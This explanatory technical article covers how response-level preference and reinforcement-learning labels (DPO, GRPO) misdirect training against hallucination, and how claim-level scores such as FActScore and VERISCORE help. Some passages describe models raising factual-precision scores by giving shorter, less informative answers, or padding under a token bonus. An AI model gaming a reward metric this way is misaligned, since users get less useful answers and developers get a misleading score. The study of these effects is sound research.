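# Response-level and fine-grained labels in training language models against hallucination

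## Preference training and the measurement of hallucination

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Some of their statements are false or unsupported by the documents the model was supposed to use, and researchers call these hallucinations. Developers try to reduce them late in training, once a model can already write fluently, by comparing or scoring its answers and shifting it towards the better ones. Much of this work judges each answer as a whole, although most answers are partly right and partly wrong.

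*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a short machine-written biography of the musician Yo-Yo Ma. According to the biography, Ma was born in Paris in 1951, is a renowned flutist, has performed at venues like the Sydney Opera House, and has made bestselling albums with the violinist Lang Lang. The birthplace and the Sydney venue are correct, but Ma was born in 1955 and plays the cello, and Lang Lang is a pianist.

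A single label on this text doesn't distinguish the wrong word, "flutist", from the correct one, "Paris". If a grader marks the text "bad" and training makes the model less likely to write it, both words become less likely, though the grader would want that only for "flutist". If the grader marks it "good", perhaps because the alternative was worse, both words become more likely.

### Tokens, probabilities and the DPO loss

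A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of the Ma biography is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, including "Paris" and "flutist", each given the tokens before it. A training step meant to raise this sum gives every term the same coefficient.

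One widely used way of setting that coefficient is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler replacement for an older two-stage procedure. In the older procedure, developers collected human comparisons between pairs of responses, trained a separate reward model to predict them, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. DPO needs only the pairs. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can write the reward in terms of the language model itself, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a quantity that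 depends on the prompt alone. That quantity cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference model. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one by a wider margin than the reference model does.

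In this formula, the label determines only which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, not how far apart they are. A pair in which one response is 90% accurate and the other 20% enters in the same form as a pair at 51% and 50%. The gradient, which gives the direction of the parameter change, has one term that raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and another that lowers the log-probability of $y_l$. The same weight multiplies both terms, and it is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. This weight varies between pairs but is the same for every token in a pair. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequence by expanding the log-ratio of a response into a sum over its sentences. If a sentence in the preferred response is false, its term has the same sign as those of the true sentences, so training raises its probability too.

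### The GRPO advantage

DPO usually works from a fixed collection of pairs. In online reinforcement learning the model instead writes new responses throughout training, a program scores them, and the scores drive the next update. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses, each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes

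$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is the advantage, the number of group standard deviations by which a response's reward is above or below the group mean. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward enters only through $r_i$.

For example, four biographies might receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, each equal to the share of its claims that are true. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Every token in the last two biographies receives a negative weight, even though most of their claims are true. The second biography's reward contributes nothing to the training update, even though that biography contains both true and false claims.

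The full update multiplies the advantage $A_i$ by a ratio for each token, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the sample. It clips this ratio so that no single step moves too far. The ratio differs between tokens, but the advantage sets the direction of the update, and standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, the normalised reward. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point in the text, so its advantages can vary within a response. GRPO drops that network to save memory and computation.

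GRPO uses a single number per response by default but does not require it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant for worked solutions in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the current step and those after it. For factual writing, the obstacle is obtaining scores for the parts of a response.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

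A mathematics problem has a final answer that a program can compare with the key. A biography has no such answer, and even its sentences are too large a unit for a clean verdict. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and found that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each response into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checked every fact against a chosen source:

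$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbf{1}[\,\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\,]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of facts in response $y$, $\mathcal{C}$ is the source, and the bracket counts 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. The result is the response's factual precision. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts that it does not decline to answer.

In the original study, human annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. Each biography contained 26 to 41 facts and cost about $4 to check. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Human checking was too expensive for the many thousands of samples used in training, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into facts and another checks each fact using retrieved passages. The best variants came within two percentage points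 of the human score on average, but they are less reliable on individual facts, and these errors matter more when the verdicts are used as rewards.

The formula also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. The score measures whether Wikipedia supports each fact, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the fact is true.

Biographies suit this procedure because nearly everything in them can be checked. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted it to answers that also contain advice, opinion and figures of speech. Its extractor takes only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. It uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what pronouns refer to. Each claim is then searched on Google, and a language model decides whether up to ten search results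 support it.

The only outcomes are "supported" and "unsupported", and "unsupported" includes claims that the search results neither confirm nor contradict. When human annotators judged 320 claims on such search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 for which the evidence was inconclusive. Training on these verdicts therefore mostly penalizes claims that a search could not confirm, some of which will be false and others merely obscure.

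Another weakness of factual precision as a training target is that a model can raise it by saying less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, that an answer with one correct fact and no errors has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to produce. When they optimised for factuality alone, answers became much shorter and less detailed. Preference data also tends to favour short answers, since the more accurate of two responses is often the shorter one, so for their DPO experiments they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

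Min and colleagues had already warned that their score ignores omissions. Their example is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she regained her place in the succession. Gu and colleagues' training raised the precision of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from 30.3% to 39.4% on biographies, even though the number of correct facts per answer fell from 16.8 to 12.2. The number of incorrect facts fell further, from 31.6 to 15.2.

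Song and colleagues counter this by adding a measure of recall. If a response contains $S$ supported claims out of $|C|$, then

$$P=\frac{S}{|C|},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with a score of 0 when $S=0$. The constant $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and they set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produce in the domain. With $K=20$, a response that makes one claim and gets it right has a precision of 1 but an $F_1$ of about 0.10. A response with 24 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.8 and an $F_1$ of about 0.89. Precision alone would rank the two the other way round. The measure remains in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts it with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and takes $K$ from the median count of supported claims only.

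Recall in this sense only counts claims, however, and does not measure whether they answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer would score well on both precision and quantity.

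### Factuality and faithfulness

These scores measure factuality, which is agreement with the world. A model that summarises a contract or answers questions from a company's accounts should meet another standard, faithfulness, which is agreement with the document it was given. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts any output that is inconsistent with its source as a faithfulness hallucination, whether or not it is factually correct. The two standards can conflict. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the text.

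The term "hallucination" has no settled definition. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, objects to equating hallucination with factual error. It reserves the term for output that is inconsistent with the input (intrinsic) or with the model's training data (extrinsic). By that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is wrong but is not hallucinating. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply in a reward, because a program can check a claim against a document or search results much more easily than against an entire training corpus.

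For training, the practical difference between the two standards is that the verifier (the model or person that judges each statement) already has the relevant document in a faithfulness task but must first find evidence in a factuality task. If that search fails, the verifier may reject a true claim. A method that works well on supplied documents may therefore do less well on open questions.

### Judging finely and assigning credit finely

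Splitting an answer into claims allows each claim to be judged separately, but researchers must still decide which parts of the answer to reward or penalise, a decision called credit assignment. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) judges individual claims and assigns rewards to specific tokens. In one of its examples, a model states that total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024, contradicting its source document. The method penalises the tokens of "11.4%" and leaves the rest of the claim alone. Li, Guo and colleagues also argue that detailed judgements do not settle how to assign the reward, because penalties alone may encourage short answers, while a fixed bonus for every supported token may encourage padding.

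The check for hallucination and the reward can both be coarse. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a verifier compares the entire response with retrieved documents in a single pass. The response receives a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, and GRPO applies the result to every token.

Tian and colleagues score individual claims but train on response-level preferences, a combination that is easy to mistake for fine-grained training. They sample ten biographies of each person, extract the claims with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and estimate the truth of each claim separately, either against Wikipedia or from a model's own confidence. They then average the estimates for each biography, and in every pair they label the biography with the higher average as the preferred response. The DPO loss uses only which biography ranked higher,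 not the estimates for individual claims.

Chen and colleagues at Meta do something similar in reinforcement learning. Their reward is the sum of the share of claims that are supported, a term that grows slowly with the number of supported claims, and a bonus when a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model. Each response gets a single reward, and subtracting the group average from it gives the advantage used for every token. Even if a verifier correctly marked Ma's birthplace as true and his instrument as false, "Paris" and "flutist" would receive the same training signal under either scheme.

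## How one label on a mixed response misdirects training

When all the statements in a response share one training signal, the harm depends on how often the signal has the wrong sign for a statement and whether those errors average out over many updates. We can work out both with simple arithmetic for idealised responses in which every sentence is wholly true or wholly false.

### Wrong signs in a preference pair

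For a preferred response $y_w$ with sentences $s_1,\dots,s_N$, the sum over sentences that Gu and colleagues derive from the DPO log-ratio is

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

The log-ratio of the rejected response expands in the same way. If $u_i$ stands for the sentences of the preferred response and $v_j$ for those of the rejected one, a single training step on the pair changes the model's parameters by

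$$\Delta\theta=\eta\beta c\left[\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_i\mid x,u_{<i})-\sum_j\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v_j\mid x,v_{<j})\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta c$ is the weight that every token in the pair shares. Nothing in this expression depends on which sentences are true. The step pushes up every sentence of the preferred response, including the false ones, and pushes down every sentence of the rejected response, including the true ones. A push that makes a false statement more likely, or a true one less likely, is a wrong-direction update.

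Suppose the two responses have the same number of sentences, with a share $p$ of true sentences in the preferred response and a share $q$ in the rejected one. The wrong pushes fall on the false part of the preferred response, $1-p$, and on the true part of the rejected response, $q$. As a share of all the sentences in the pair they make up

$$\frac{(1-p)+q}{2}=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{p-q}{2}$$

The counts below are for two ten-sentence responses, a preferred one with 7 true sentences and a rejected one with 4.

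| | Preferred response (pushed up) | Rejected response (pushed down) |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 7 | 4, wrong direction |
| False sentences | 3, wrong direction | 6 |

Seven of the 20 pushes, or 35%, go the wrong way. This share depends only on the gap in accuracy between the two responses. With accuracies of 90% and 20%, 15% of the pushes go the wrong way, while with 51% and 50%, the share is 49.5%, which is close to chance. Because a wider gap means fewer wrong pushes, there is reason to pair the best and worst of several sampled responses, as Gu and colleagues do. If an annotator picks the wrong winner in the 7-and-4 pair, every push is reversed and 65% go the wrong way.

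The problem can be worse when the two responses differ in length. Suppose the preferred response has 5 sentences, 4 of them true, and the rejected response has 15, 9 of them true. The preferred response is more accurate, at 80% against 60%, but training still pushes 10 of the 20 sentences the wrong way, making one false sentence more likely and nine true sentences less likely. Preference data that favours short, accurate answers will contain many such pairs.

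The table also shows why response-level training can work. True sentences get 7 pushes up and 4 down, and false ones get 3 up and 6 down. Over many pairs, training favours true sentences on balance, even though about a third of the pushes in each pair raise false sentences or lower true ones.

### Sentences that both responses contain

Two answers by the same model to the same question tend to overlap. A sentence that occurs in both gets one push up and one push down, so the correct push opposes the wrong one. If the two cancelled exactly, $k$ shared sentences would reduce the wrong pushes in the example from 7 to $7-k$ and the total from 20 to $20-2k$. The share of pushes in the wrong direction would fall to 29% with 3 shared sentences and to 20% with 5.

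However, the gradients cancel exactly only if the text before the sentence is also identical. The probability the model assigns to "He was born in Paris" depends on the preceding text, so it is different after "Ma is a cellist" than after "Ma is a flutist". The gradients also differ, so subtracting one from the other leaves a remainder.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyzed the effect of this remainder in a simplified model. They compared two responses that differ in a single token in the middle, and assumed that the shared words after it are at least as probable in the preferred response as in the rejected one. After one DPO step, the words before the differing token keep their probability in the preferred response, the differing token becomes more probable, and the shared words after it become less probable. The longer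 the shared ending, the greater the total drop in probability. A true sentence that both answers contain can therefore become less likely merely because it comes after the differing token.

Their broader result concerns the whole response. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, then after a small step

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\left(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

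The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, and $C$ is a positive constant for the step. The preferred response gains probability only if the inner product is smaller than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the rejected response loses probability only if it is smaller than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. If the inner product lies between these two squared norms, the probabilities of both responses rise or both fall, although the margin still widens. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

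In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, DPO tended to lower both log-probabilities. In a smaller test to isolate the role of shared text, they trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to state whether a short message was positive or negative. When the answer was one word, training raised the probability of the correct word. When both answers continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and its negative counterpart, the probability of the correct answer fell, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer.

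The 35% in the example therefore counts pushes rather than final changes in probability. A false sentence in the preferred response may become less likely because the whole response does. When both responses become less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers, and the pair contains no information about whether those answers are true.

Yuan and colleagues argue for finer credit assignment without appealing to truth. They suggest contrasting only the tokens that distinguish the two responses, and their test cases are pairs that differ in one decisive word. But two biographies of the same person differ in many places, not all of which matter, so contrasting every difference would still make some true statements less likely. A mask based on truth, such as Gu and colleagues', would drop a shared true sentence only from the rejected response, so training on the chosen response would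 still make that sentence more likely.

### Noise and bias in reinforcement learning

Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes 10-sentence responses, and each sentence is independently true with probability 0.8. The reward is the share of true sentences, and the group is large enough that its average reward is 0.8. Responses with fewer than 8 true sentences then receive a negative advantage, and responses with more than 8 receive a positive one.

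A particular true sentence is in a response below the average if at most six of the other nine are true. The probability of that is

$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(9,0.8)\le 6)\approx 0.26$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(9,0.8)$ is the number of true sentences among nine. Training therefore pushes a true sentence down about 26% of the time. A false sentence is in an above-average response only if all nine others are true, which has a probability of $0.8^9$, or about 13%. In another 30% of cases, for true and false sentences alike, the response has exactly eight true sentences and its advantage is zero.

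Both error rates are higher when groups are small. With eight responses per group, a common size, the group average varies around 0.8, so a response with exactly eight true sentences may fall above or below it. The error rates then rise to about 40% and 27%.

On average, however, the effect is in the right direction. A true sentence receives an average advantage of +0.16 and a false one −0.63, in units of the group's standard deviation. Whether a sentence is true doesn't change how likely the other nine are to be true, so they add the same expected amount to the reward in both cases, and the difference in average advantage comes from the sentence itself. The errors in single updates are therefore variance, or noise, rather than bias, which would make the average point in the wrong direction.

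Noise still matters because training runs are finite. The other nine sentences give the advantage a standard deviation of about 0.95, six times the average gain of a true sentence. A true sentence must therefore appear about 36 times before its average gain equals the standard error of that average. For a response of $n$ sentences, the required number of appearances is $(n-1)p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability that a sentence is true, so with 30 sentences it rises to 116. A correct label on the sentence itself would give the right direction the first time the sentence appeared.

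With the kind of reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues use, a response gets 1 if it is wholly true and 0 otherwise. The chance that all ten sentences are true is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so the group's average reward is about 0.11.

| | Reward is the share of true sentences | Reward is 1 only if all are true |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence pushed down | 26% | 87% |
| False sentence pushed up | 13% | 0% |
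| Average advantage of a true sentence | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Average advantage of a false sentence | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| Appearances before a true sentence's average gain equals its statistical error | 36 | 161 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, one false sentence sets the reward to 0, so a false sentence never receives a positive advantage. A true sentence receives one only if the other nine sentences are also true. Otherwise its advantage is −0.35, a small penalty because a reward of 0 is only slightly below the average of 0.11. A wholly true response is rare, but its advantage of +2.88 is large enough to outweigh the more frequent penalties, so true sentences again have a positive advantage on average.

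This reward is noisier in the example. In about 40% of groups of eight, no response is entirely true, so all rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. If the model improves until each sentence is true with probability 0.98, training pushes a true sentence down only 17% of the time, but with an advantage of −2.1 instead of −0.35. Li and colleagues show in their analysis of *BALTO* that this penalty grows without limit as the share of faithful responses approaches 1.

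### How localised hallucinations are in practice

In the worked example, a fifth of the sentences contain errors. In answers based on a supplied document, errors can make up a much smaller share of the text. Li and colleagues ran a pilot study of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions whose answers must agree with the numerical evidence provided. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, and the median was 1.87%. But when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one response with a hallucination.

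A wrong figure or date is usually a tiny part of an answer, but most groups of answers contain at least one. With an all-or-nothing reward, a response that contains one wrong number gets a negative advantage on all of its tokens, including the roughly 97% that are not hallucinated. Some of those are connecting words that assert nothing, so fewer than 97% of the tokens state correct facts.

The pilot also found that 76.6% of all hallucinations were in groups where at least five of the eight responses hallucinated. In some of these groups, all eight responses fail under an all-or-nothing reward. Their rewards are then identical, so GRPO makes no correction, even though these questions may need it most.

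Li and colleagues split the update for a penalised response into a sum over its hallucinated tokens and a sum over its faithful factual tokens. They argue that the second, unwanted sum can dominate because faithful tokens are far more numerous. This is true for a single response, but it doesn't follow for the average over many responses, where updates on faithful tokens from good and bad samples largely cancel, as in the ten-sentence example. The pilot measures how sparse the errors are, and thus how much noise there is to average away, but not how much of that noise remains after training.

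Research on mathematical reasoning comes closer to measuring the effect on learning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in responses that had received a positive advantage during the first 50 GRPO updates of a small Qwen model. They found between 1,942 and 3,119 erroneous tokens at each checkpoint, all carrying the same positive credit as the correct steps around them. Such errors persisted throughout the period, as one would expect if the model keeps making new mistakes in answers that turn out right. The counts alone do not show that training was making the mistakes more common.

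They also built an artificial task in which they knew the value of every step, and compared using one advantage for the entire sequence with basing credit on each step's own reward. Step-level credit did better in every setting, and its lead grew with longer sequences, smaller groups and fewer good options per step. The arithmetic above also predicts more noise with longer sequences and smaller groups. However, this was a toy problem with perfect step labels, and no verifier of factual claims is perfect.

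### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Averaging works only if a sentence appears many times, with different sentences around it. Reinforcement learning provides some of that variety because the model writes new responses for each update. A false birthplace may appear in an otherwise good biography in one group and in a poor one in the next, and over time its average advantage reflects whether the birthplace itself is correct.

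In DPO with a fixed collection of pairs, each sentence always appears with the same other sentences. If a preferred response contains a false sentence, every pass through the data pushes that sentence's probability up. More passes repeat the accident of how the pair was drawn instead of averaging it out. The pushes shrink as the model comes to favour the preferred response, but they don't change sign.

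The pairs contain sentences that the model was likely to write before training, so they also become less representative of its errors as it changes. In one of Gu and colleagues' comparisons, training Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of its own responses gave a factuality score of 77.5% on their test set, against 59.4% when another model had written the pairs. Both runs used a sentence mask and fixed data, so the comparison is evidence that pairs should resemble what the model itself writes, but it does not test whether refreshing them during training helps.

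Li and colleagues compare DPO with GRPO, both starting from Qwen3-8B, with the share of correct claims as GRPO's reward. On RAGTruth, a collection of tasks based on supplied documents, the share of responses without hallucinations rose from 40.4% to 52.4% with DPO and to 92.0% with GRPO. Fresh samples may explain part of this difference, but the two runs also differed in their training objective and in how they used the verifier's scores.

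Online training does not guarantee enough repetition for every fact either. If a run draws eight responses to a question and returns to it only a few times, a particular birthplace will appear a few dozen times at most, which is about as many repetitions as a true sentence needs in the ten-sentence example. Much of the averaging must happen across questions, through parameters that govern general habits such as giving an exact date when the model is unsure of it. Response-level labels should therefore correct a widespread habit more reliably than an isolated false belief. DPO also averages across questions, so its disadvantage should be greatest for statements that appear in only one or two pairs.

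### When an early error causes later ones

The worked examples treat sentences as independent, but in real text each sentence depends on the ones before it, and an early error can lead to later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time and then justified it. When the answer was wrong, the justification was usually false too. For example, GPT-4 claimed that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

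Across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of such false justifications as wrong in a new session, and GPT-4 identified 87%. This suggests that the later errors came largely from consistency with the first one rather than from missing knowledge. Both models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the models could not work out in a single step. They suggested that the same thing happens in open-ended writing but did not test it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that false text in the context strengthens the model's learned association with further false text, an explanation that would also apply to open-ended writing.

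Such dependence improves a response-level signal in one respect, because the reward then includes the damage that a false opening does to later sentences. Suppose the first of ten sentences is true with probability 0.8, and each later sentence is true with probability 0.85 if the first is true and 0.6 if it is false. The average accuracy is still 0.8, but the expected reward differs by 0.325 between responses with a true and a false opening, instead of 0.1 when sentences are independent. Training lowers the probability of a true opening 14% of the time instead of 26%, and raises the probability of a false one 1% of the time instead of 13%.

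Labeling each sentence separately would penalize the first sentence only for its own falsehood, not for the later errors it caused, and would penalize the later sentences for errors they inherited. A method with fine-grained labels can account for a step's effect on later steps by adding their scores to its own, as the step-level variant in *DeepSeekMath* does, but this also brings back some of the noise from the later steps.

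Dependence between sentences makes the problem worse for later ones. A true sentence that follows a false opening is part of a response that is probably below average anyway, and in the example it receives a negative advantage 89% of the time. A false sentence in the same place would receive an even lower advantage on average, so the expected update still favours the true one. But a single update usually discourages the model from returning to the truth after a mistake. Zhang and colleagues observed GPT-4 correcting itself in a small number of cases and wanted models to do so more often. Behaviour that rare appears in few samples, so it benefits little from averaging.

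### Whether outcome labels contain enough information

In reinforcement learning theory, a label on a complete result is called outcome supervision and a label on each step is called process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision doesn't require much more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

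Their method first turns outcome labels into step labels by searching a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one, $\hat r$, whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. Three short biographies, each labeled only with its number of true claims, show why this can work. The first says that Ma was born in Paris and plays the flute, and has one true claim. The second says Paris and the cello, and has two. The third says Lyon and the cello, and has one. Comparing the totals shows that "cello" is worth one more than "flute", and "Paris" one more than "Lyon".

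For a model $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true expected total reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the value that the inferred step rewards predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

where the sign $\lesssim$ omits a constant, $H$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of labelled responses. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the model that produced the data did.

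The proof must account for errors that cancel out. An inferred reward may overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, so the total looks right. But if many paths with different beginnings and endings pass through the same intermediate state, the errors would have to cancel in every combination of beginning and ending. That is possible only if the errors before that state add up to nearly the same amount on every path, as do the errors after it.

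The conditions fit language models poorly. The true step rewards must be among the candidates, and the outcome must be their sum. The share of true sentences in a response of fixed length is such a sum, but an all-or-nothing reward is a product of the sentence verdicts. More seriously, the argument relies on different paths reaching the same state. When a language model writes token by token, the state is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that coverage of states and actions then essentially becomes coverage of complete responses, which can be exponentially harder to achieve.

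The theorem also concerns a procedure that infers step rewards before updating the model, whereas GRPO and DPO apply the outcome to every token. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms rather than a lack of information in outcome labels. Someone who has to use GRPO can accept that conclusion and still prefer fine-grained labels, since they directly supply information that the algorithm would otherwise extract slowly. The polynomial factors can also be large. The theorem's upper bound on the number of labelled responses grows with the cube of the number of steps, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps.

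Jia and colleagues analyse another way to derive step rewards from outcome rewards. A trainer can stop a response partway, have the model complete it several times, and compare the average final reward with and without a given step. They prove that this difference, called the step's advantage, can serve as a valid step reward. For long factual answers, this method would need no claim-level labels, but the verifier would have to check every completion.

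Their result assumes a fixed dataset. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper with one more collaborator, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study the case in which the model gathers its own data. They find that learning from outcomes alone is again feasible for a broad class of problems, with a number of samples that grows polynomially. But they also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on $d$ hidden parameters, in which any method that sees only outcomes needs a number of samples exponential in $d$, while known methods need roughly $d^2$ with a reward at each step. The problem is artificial and doesn't resemble any writing task, but it shows that the two kinds of label are not equivalent in general.

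## Correcting the labels while keeping them on whole responses

A preference label can mislead training in two ways. It may favour the less factual of two responses, or it may favour the more factual one and still make that response's false sentences more likely. In the earlier example of two ten-sentence responses with 7 and 4 true sentences, correcting a wrong label reduces the share of sentences whose probability is pushed in the wrong direction from 65% to 35%. No label on whole responses can do better for that pair. The methods below correct which response is preferred, but they do not reduce the remaining 35%.

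### Misordered pairs

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misordered pair. When the question is what the capital of Australia is, an annotator may prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney to the bare answer "Canberra", and DPO then makes "Sydney" more likely.

*RE-PO* (2025) describes a pair of responses from a dataset built on UltraFeedback, a preference collection that GPT-4 scored. In a topic-classification task, both responses give the correct category number. The rejected one adds a short explanation and stops, while the preferred one then classifies a long list of other items, some wrongly. The RE-PO method estimates how reliable each label is and trains less on doubtful ones. It gives this label a confidence of about 0.04, which almost removes the pair from training.

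Disputed orderings are common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a separately trained reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's orderings, and that human agreement with the dataset was only 59–68%. Filtering out the disputed pairs improved Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks. These figures concern overall quality, so we can't infer from them how many pairs are misordered on factual accuracy.

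### Ranking by truth: FactTune and FLAME

FactTune, a 2023 method from Tian and colleagues, avoids the problem by building new pairs of responses and ranking the responses in each pair by the average truth of their claims. One version estimates truth from a model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 7B, an early open model from Meta, answers it 20 times. A program groups equivalent answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.

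This score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether its answer matches the claim. If a biography says that Ma plays the flute and 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", the false claim still scores 0.95. The method therefore relies on false claims occurring mostly where the model's answers vary.

FactTune uses every pair of sampled responses except ties. Ten biographies for each of 296 people give up to 45 pairs per person and about 13,000 in all. When two scores are nearly equal, a small scoring error can reverse which response is labeled as better.

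On biographies, Llama-2 7B began with 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect claims per response. Training on the Wikipedia-based ranking raised correct claims to 17.1 and cut incorrect ones to 2.0. Training on the confidence-based ranking cut incorrect claims to 2.1, but correct claims also fell slightly, to 11.3. On medical questions, the share of correct claims rose from 64% to 78% with the Wikipedia-based ranking and to 70% with the confidence-based one. Human fact-checkers also found that training on the Wikipedia-based ranking raised Llama-1's share of correct claims on biographies from 58% to 85%, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the automatic score.

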